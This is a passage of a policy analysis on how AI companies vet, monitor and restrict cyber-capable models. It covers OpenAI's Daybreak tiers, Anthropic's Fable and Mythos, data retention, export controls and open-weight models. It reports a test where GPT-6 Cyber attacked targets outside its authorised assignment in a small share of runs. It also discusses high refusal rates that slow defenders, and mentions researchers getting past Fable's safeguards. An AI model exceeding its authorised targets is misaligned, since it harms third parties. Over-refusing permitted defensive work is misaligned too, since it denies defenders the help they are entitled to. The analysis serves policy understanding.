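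What approval unlocks depends on the model.

| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
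| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue therefore offers the least on the newest models. In September, OpenAI promised to extend Astra's advanced cyber functions to Blue, and Riley reported in November that OpenAI was giving more organisations and individual researchers early access. According to the help pages, most Blue users still get Astra's standard safeguards, so a defender with Blue approval may gain nothing from it on the model they most want.

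After a firm is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and in OpenAI's newer software the user also has to select it for a request. Someone who steals a key from a project without Daybreak is therefore subject to the standard safeguards.

Applicants also accept the contract terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. The customer may use its access only for authorised defensive work by its own staff and must report suspected theft of its credentials at once. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. A customer that breaks the terms has to cover third parties' losses, and the usual cap on its liability doesn't apply. These terms give a real security firm with assets to lose a reason to supervise its staff, but they wouldn't deter an intelligence service using a front company.

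Customers approved for Daybreak must arrange zero data retention (ZDR) separately. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits under ZDR or on other companies' platforms, where it has less information about the user, according to Botcrawl. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI now requires projects with ZDR to also have Private Safety Processing (PSP), the automated monitoring described earlier. OpenAI's help pages do not list this requirement for Blue or GPT-5.6 Cyber.

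### How one lever can replace another

The companies' current offers show the three levers in different positions.

| Product and terms | What the model will do | Who may use it | What records exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | Blocks most advanced cyber work | Anyone | 30 days of text |
| Claude Fable 5.2, temporary exemption | Blocks most advanced cyber work | Firms that Anthropic accepts | No routine storage |
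| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Blocks less | Approved partners | 30 days of text |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Answers most advanced requests | Businesses with Red | OpenAI's logs, or none under a separate ZDR agreement |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Refuses less than Astra | Businesses with Red and a separate approval | OpenAI's logs, or PSP under ZDR |

A bank that moves from Fable's default terms to the exemption keeps the same capabilities and leaves no routine records, because Anthropic trusts it. A Glasswing partner that moves from Fable to Mythos gets more help with security work but must still accept prompt retention. OpenAI tightened both identity checks and monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger model that refuses few requests.

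An invented example shows how much vetting a provider needs to replace refusals. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users of a public model is an attacker, that the model's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and that stored records expose half of the remainder in time. The share of users who succeed in an attack is

1/10,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 in 400,000.

Suppose the provider offers a cyber version whose safeguards stop only 5% of attackers. To keep the same result, vetting has to make attackers 19 times rarer, or 1 in 190,000 users. If the provider also stops keeping the records, vetting has to make attackers 38 times rarer. The target should be even stricter, because each successful attacker would have a more capable model.

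Vetting may not keep attackers that rare, because it checks who applied for an account and not who is using it. If thieves obtained the credentials of 1 in 20,000 approved users, attackers would be more than nine times too common even if every applicant were honest. Account security therefore matters a great deal in these programmes. By default, GPT-6 Cyber's API accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen key is of little use from the thief's own machine.

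These controls also affect each other. OpenAI needs to know something about an account's history before it can classify the account as high-risk and make Astra refuse more of its requests. Without records, a provider has less reason to treat one customer more strictly than another.

OpenAI has also trained the model to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. Riley describes a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave the model a hard assignment surrounded by other services that were deliberately easy to compromise. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went outside its assignment in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. This training protects third parties from an agent that goes outside its assignment, but it does little against a user who lies about which targets are authorised.

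### A hospital, a penetration-testing firm and an anonymous developer

Suppose a hospital wants to check the code of its patient website and investigate a possible intrusion. OpenAI can easily confirm that the hospital exists and has a network to defend. Blue covers this work, and the hospital doesn't need a model that links exploits together. The hospital might not have to pay full price, because OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak over six months for groups that include nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure.

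The hospital's main difficulty is that its prompts could contain patients' details. The simplest solution is to do security work in a separate project where staff never use patient data. A hospital that can't keep the two apart needs ZDR or a health-data agreement, and Blue approval provides neither. A hospital's strong identity helps it negotiate for privacy, but PSP would send alerts to a security team that a small hospital may not have.

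A penetration-testing firm needs the model to do far more, but Fable 5 blocks its work by design, and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced requests, even with Blue. Red suits this firm, and OpenAI allows it to test systems it does not own if it has explicit permission. The firm can't let its clients use Daybreak themselves. To build the models into a product, it has to join a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI works with it on safeguards and controls.

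Under ZDR with PSP, the firm also risks suspension over alerts on authorised work, so it would be sensible to keep clients' written permission ready for an appeal. Individuals can't normally apply for Red, so a freelance tester doing the same work is limited to Blue unless they register a business and OpenAI accepts it.

The anonymous developer might be the maintainer of the file-sharing program from the earlier example, working under a pseudonym. A provider that doesn't know who the developer is has to use the other two levers. It can offer Fable, which blocks advanced security work and keeps 30 days of records, or Astra with its standard refusals. The maintainer can get Blue by proving who they are, but some people use pseudonyms because they live under governments that punish them for their work.

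The maintainer can benefit without having access, because approved researchers can search the program for flaws and send the maintainer the results with a patch. OpenAI has used GPT-6 Cyber this way. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company disclosed 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But under this arrangement someone else decides which programs to examine, and the file-sharing program may be too obscure to be chosen.

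### The case for defenders first and the objections

OpenAI argues that defenders need early access because attackers will soon use AI to run fast, fully autonomous attacks, leaving limited time to prepare. The argument is strongest for flaws in shared software. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, nobody can exploit that flaw, whatever model they have.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high-severity. The model also helped write working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, a price at which few companies could hire a professional researcher to do the same work.

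But early access works only if the defenders who receive it can patch flaws about as fast as the model finds them. Riley reports that Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, which suggests that some were still open in early November. Forrester expected the new models to exhaust the teams that sort and repair reported flaws, and noted that volunteer maintainers might not have time for this work.

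Critics object to private companies choosing who counts as a defender. Forrester complained that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of Fable's safeguards without any real public governance, although they affect security teams around the world. It also predicted that approval requirements and high prices would widen the gap between organisations that can afford these models and those that can't. OpenAI's policies support the first complaint. The company does not guarantee access even to customers who have signed a contract or made a purchase, and its help pages describe no independent body that could overturn a rejection.

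Some researchers go further and argue that the limits on Blue help attackers. According to The Vanguard USA, they told TechCrunch that they are at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. The researchers' complaint concerns requests that an open-weight model can already answer, because refusing them slows defenders but barely hinders attackers. The complaint is weaker for the linked exploits that only the strongest models can produce.

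OpenAI has responded to the charge of exclusivity by admitting more people, and it says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Larger programmes are fairer to small firms, but they make vetting harder and give thieves more accounts to steal. A provider could make a programme fairer without enlarging it if it published how many applicants it rejects and why, and let an outside panel hear appeals.

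### Voluntary rules and an export order

The US government has used both persuasion and compulsion within the same month. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber skills. The agencies would also decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", a government term unrelated to Anthropic's covered models.

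The order also called for a framework under which developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for 30 days before release. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) notes that Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would harm American competitiveness. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the signed version disclaims any power to require licences or approval before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, including a review period that the government manages. Since the test is classified, customers and smaller developers can't check where the government has set the threshold.

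On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the ban included its own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June.

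The government acted after learning how Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Besides finding flaws, the model had demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the demonstration succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the suspension denied every customer Fable in order to withhold help that anyone could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. It also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

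Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale with four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government official would still need independent tests before accepting that score, because the companies drafting the scale could have their own products suspended.

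The suspension probably made cooperation less optional than the order suggests. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, and provide computing power for government research. Bove (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

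Nationality is a poor guide to whether someone is an attacker, since criminals may hold any passport and foreign hospitals need protection as much as American ones. But it could become part of vetting if officials can suspend a model over its users' nationality. At the end of June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the U.S. government on restoring Mythos 5 to its foreign partners, so a European bank's access to a defensive tool depended partly on U.S. officials.

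According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the executive order also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Stored prompts can provide evidence for these prosecutions.

### Models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its refusals, nobody checks who they are, and any records stay on their own machine. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

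If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, they would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, June's Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027, and September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. These dates are only a projection, because open-weight developers may not repeat the latest jumps as quickly. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) dates OpenAI's subsidy for defenders to September. The subsidy would run out around March 2027, near the end of the projected period.

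On this view, access rules delay the spread of a capability by a few months. The delay helps defenders who use it to find and repair flaws, but it does little good if the repairs take a year. Patching quickly is therefore as important as vetting users well. A hospital that runs ten-year-old equipment it cannot update will gain little from its software suppliers' early access.

Access rules can still matter after open-weight models catch up, because running a very large model takes expensive hardware and some skill. The attackers in Anthropic's September threat report still relied on its weaker models instead of running their own, although those cases can't be used to estimate how many others have already switched.

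Progress in open-weight models should also change what providers block. Anthropic's cyber categories already allow for this, because finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models would miss it. As downloadable models improve, more work should move into the low-risk category. If Anthropic does not keep moving the boundary, Fable's blocks will increasingly affect people who follow the rules. Storing prompts for a month is likewise most useful for the newest models, whose abilities attackers can't get anywhere else.
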